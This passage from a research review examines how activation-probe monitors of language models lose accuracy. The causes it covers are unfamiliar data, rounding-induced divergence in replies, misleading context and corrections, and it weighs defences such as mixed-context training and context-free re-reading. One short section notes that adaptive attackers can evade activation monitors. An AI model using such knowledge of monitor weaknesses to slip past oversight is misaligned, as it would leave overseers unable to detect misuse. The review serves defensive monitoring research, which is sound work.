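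Unfamiliar data reduced the probes' performance far more than typos did. When the team tested the probes on a dataset left out of training, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design. On the seven left-out datasets that contained both malicious and benign messages, the single-token probe detected only 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false-alarm rate. The added text raised this to 47.2%.

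Probes for factual and mathematical answers also lose accuracy on new data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.630 on another set, with the model unchanged. Describing each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples raised this to 0.753. This method also gave gains of up to 0.131 on trivia, but did not improve probes for harmful content on average. If a probe becomes less accurate after demonstrations are added to the prompt, the cause could therefore be unfamiliar questions as well as the demonstrations.

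### The model's own words

A monitor that reads a reply also depends on which words the model writes. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran the same prompts through three models while varying the numerical precision and the number of prompts processed together. These changes slightly alter the rounding of the activations without changing the meaning of the input.

Only 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes that read the prompt. But tiny rounding differences sometimes changed the next word of a reply, and the text diverged from there. In a common 16-bit format, changing the number of prompts processed together made a quarter of the replies diverge by the 20th token. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where it had not.

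The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews or detected spam in the original prompt, so the right verdict stayed the same when the model added words. The changes in the probes' verdicts must therefore have come mainly from the added words. These changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so between half and eight ninths of them did not show up in overall accuracy. Khatri recommends comparing verdicts example by example, which would also suit tests of demonstrations.

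### Errors in using the context

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested a monitor that is closer to a correctness probe. Their prompts assign eight tasks to eight names, add 64 random tokens, and ask which task was assigned to one of the names. The assignments change every time, so a model can't answer from its training. The team trained a probe to predict the right task from the activations at the end of the question.

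Across 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe identified the right task in about 32% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random from the eight tasks in the prompt. When the team changed only the name in the question, the probe's prediction tended to change to match, so the probe wasn't just detecting which tasks appeared.

The probe's confidence predicted the model's errors no better than the model's own confidence did, because the probe could be confidently right when the model was wrong. The team instead compared the probe's choice with the model's answer. If the probe chose "deliver" with a confidence of 0.8, the score was +0.8 when the model also answered "deliver" and −0.8 when it gave another task. This score predicted errors better than the model's own confidence by 0.079 in AUROC, averaged over 16 models. Its advantage over the entropy of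 the model's answer probabilities was only 0.025, which could be due to chance.

The team then changed the prompts for six models without retraining the probe. This table shows the probe's average advantage over each model's own confidence.

| Change since training | Average advantage in AUROC | Lowest and highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.018, 0.206 |
| New names and tasks | 0.110 | 0.039, 0.174 |
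| New distracting text | 0.104 | 0.032, 0.184 |
| Different amount of interference | 0.086 | 0.040, 0.134 |
| New names, tasks and distracting text | 0.074 | −0.081, 0.177 |
| New distracting text and amount of interference | 0.073 | −0.149, 0.183 |

The advantage averaged 0.100 across the three single changes. It was positive in every model for each single change, but became negative in one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, when two changes were combined. This is encouraging evidence that a frozen probe can still work after moderate changes in context.

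However, the table gives only the difference between two detectors. The probe could have become less accurate and still kept its advantage if the model's own confidence got worse too. The result for new tasks is also hard to interpret, because a probe that chooses from a fixed list cannot identify a task outside it, and the paper does not explain how it handled such tasks.

The experiment doesn't test false context, because the right answer in these prompts is whatever the prompt assigned. In a version where a later instruction replaced an earlier assignment, the probe did little better than chance on the model's errors, which suggests that it may be unreliable after corrections. Conversations often contain such changes, as do prompts whose later examples contradict earlier ones.

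### Misleading context and deliberate evasion

None of these studies of monitors compared true and false context, so the best evidence that misleading context can defeat a probe comes from research on truth probes. Lampinen et al. and von Klinski et al. both reversed some probes' readings, but their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Research has also shown that attackers can evade activation monitors. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Error rates on ordinary prompts are therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor performs against an attacker.

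### From misuse to confidence

Most of these monitors detect misuse, and sensitivity to context can be useful for that. If a later message reveals that someone wants to break into a company's network, an earlier question about its software should look more suspicious. The same sensitivity can be harmful in a truth probe, because the correct reading for the statement about the Nile is the same whatever else the prompt contains.

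The finding about typos probably applies to confidence probes too, because many truth and correctness probes also read a single token near the end. The finding about dilution in long prompts applies less well, because a probe that reads only the answer token does not average over the rest of the prompt, although attention can still bring the prompt's influence to that token. The effect sizes may not apply at all, since they depend on the task, the model and the cut-off.

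Misuse probes may also have an ambiguity like the one between truth and the expected answer. If the model would refuse every malicious request in the training data, developers can't tell whether the probe detects malice or an upcoming refusal. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be detecting malicious content.

### Training and refitting

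Training on varied contexts is the defence with the most evidence behind it. After this training, the attention probe missed almost no long attacks and recovered most of the performance lost to typos. Anthropic gives extra weight to long agent tasks in its training data and adds attacks generated by automated testers.

Coverage and cost limit mixed-context training as a defence. It did not protect Lampinen and colleagues' probe in conversations unlike the probe's training prompts. To cover demonstrations, the training set should include examples with correct, swapped and random labels in several orders, always with the real facts as the probe's target. It should also include irrelevant text of the same length, or the probe may learn to respond to the presence of examples.

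Developers can also compare a frozen probe with a refitted one on labelled questions in the new context. If only the refitted probe works, the monitor needs an update. If both fail, the information may still be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

As in Jayabahu's game, the labelled set needs cases where the true answer and the expected answer differ. Developers can build such cases for planned tests, but live conversations are not labelled.

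In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), realigning the activations without labels restored the frozen monitor in all 111 cases that needed repair after a model update. The effects of context are probably harder to correct for. An update applies to every later prompt, so developers can measure its effect once, but the effect of a conversation can vary by topic and from turn to turn.

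### Reading several layers

A monitor could read several layers and raise an alarm when they disagree. This might have worked in Jayabahu's game, where the inversion appeared only in later layers.

Comparing layers would have failed in Gemma 3 27B, because all the usable layers would have given the same wrong reading. Following predictions across layers also added little when Belrose and colleagues tried to detect injected prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not compare their one-layer probes with probes that read every layer, so their results do not show how much extra layers would help against misuse.

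### Asking again without the context

A more direct defence would be to put the model's claim into a fresh prompt, with no demonstrations or earlier conversation, and read the truth probe there. If the model answers "false" to the Nile statement after mislabelled examples, a high probe score on the bare statement would reveal the conflict. The fresh prompt needs the same format as the probe's training data, because an added question or answer cue can change the score.

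*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) suggests that a separate reading can be nearly as accurate as one taken from the original computation. Monitors trained on interactions without the original model context kept most of their predictive power. Those with access to the original computation had an AUROC at most 0.014 higher than the best alternative. But the study did not remove misleading examples, so it doesn't show that a separate reading would correct one that such examples had reversed.

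Some claims also cannot be understood without their context. In "She signed it the next day", only the earlier sentences identify the person, the document and the date. A language model could rewrite the claim to stand alone, but the same misleading text might affect the rewrite. Sometimes the context also correctly contradicts what the model learned in training, as when a retrieved document reports a later event. A conflict between the two readings is therefore a reason to check the answer, but it does not show which reading is correct.

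Removing the context could make misuse harder to detect, since a request may look harmless without the turns that reveal its purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that examining outputs in isolation left earlier systems vulnerable, and its new classifiers evaluate each reply within the full conversation. A developer who wants to monitor both misuse and truth may therefore need one reading with the context and one without it.

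Regular checks of a monitor could also miss a reversal, since its readings could be right on general facts but reversed on the conversation's topic. Adding questions on the topic would not help if developers looked only at the average. If 95% of 90 general readings are right and all ten readings on the topic are wrong, overall accuracy is still 85.5%. A better check would score the questions on the topic separately, base them on facts that developers can verify, and ask them in a copy of the conversation so that they don't become part of the original's context.
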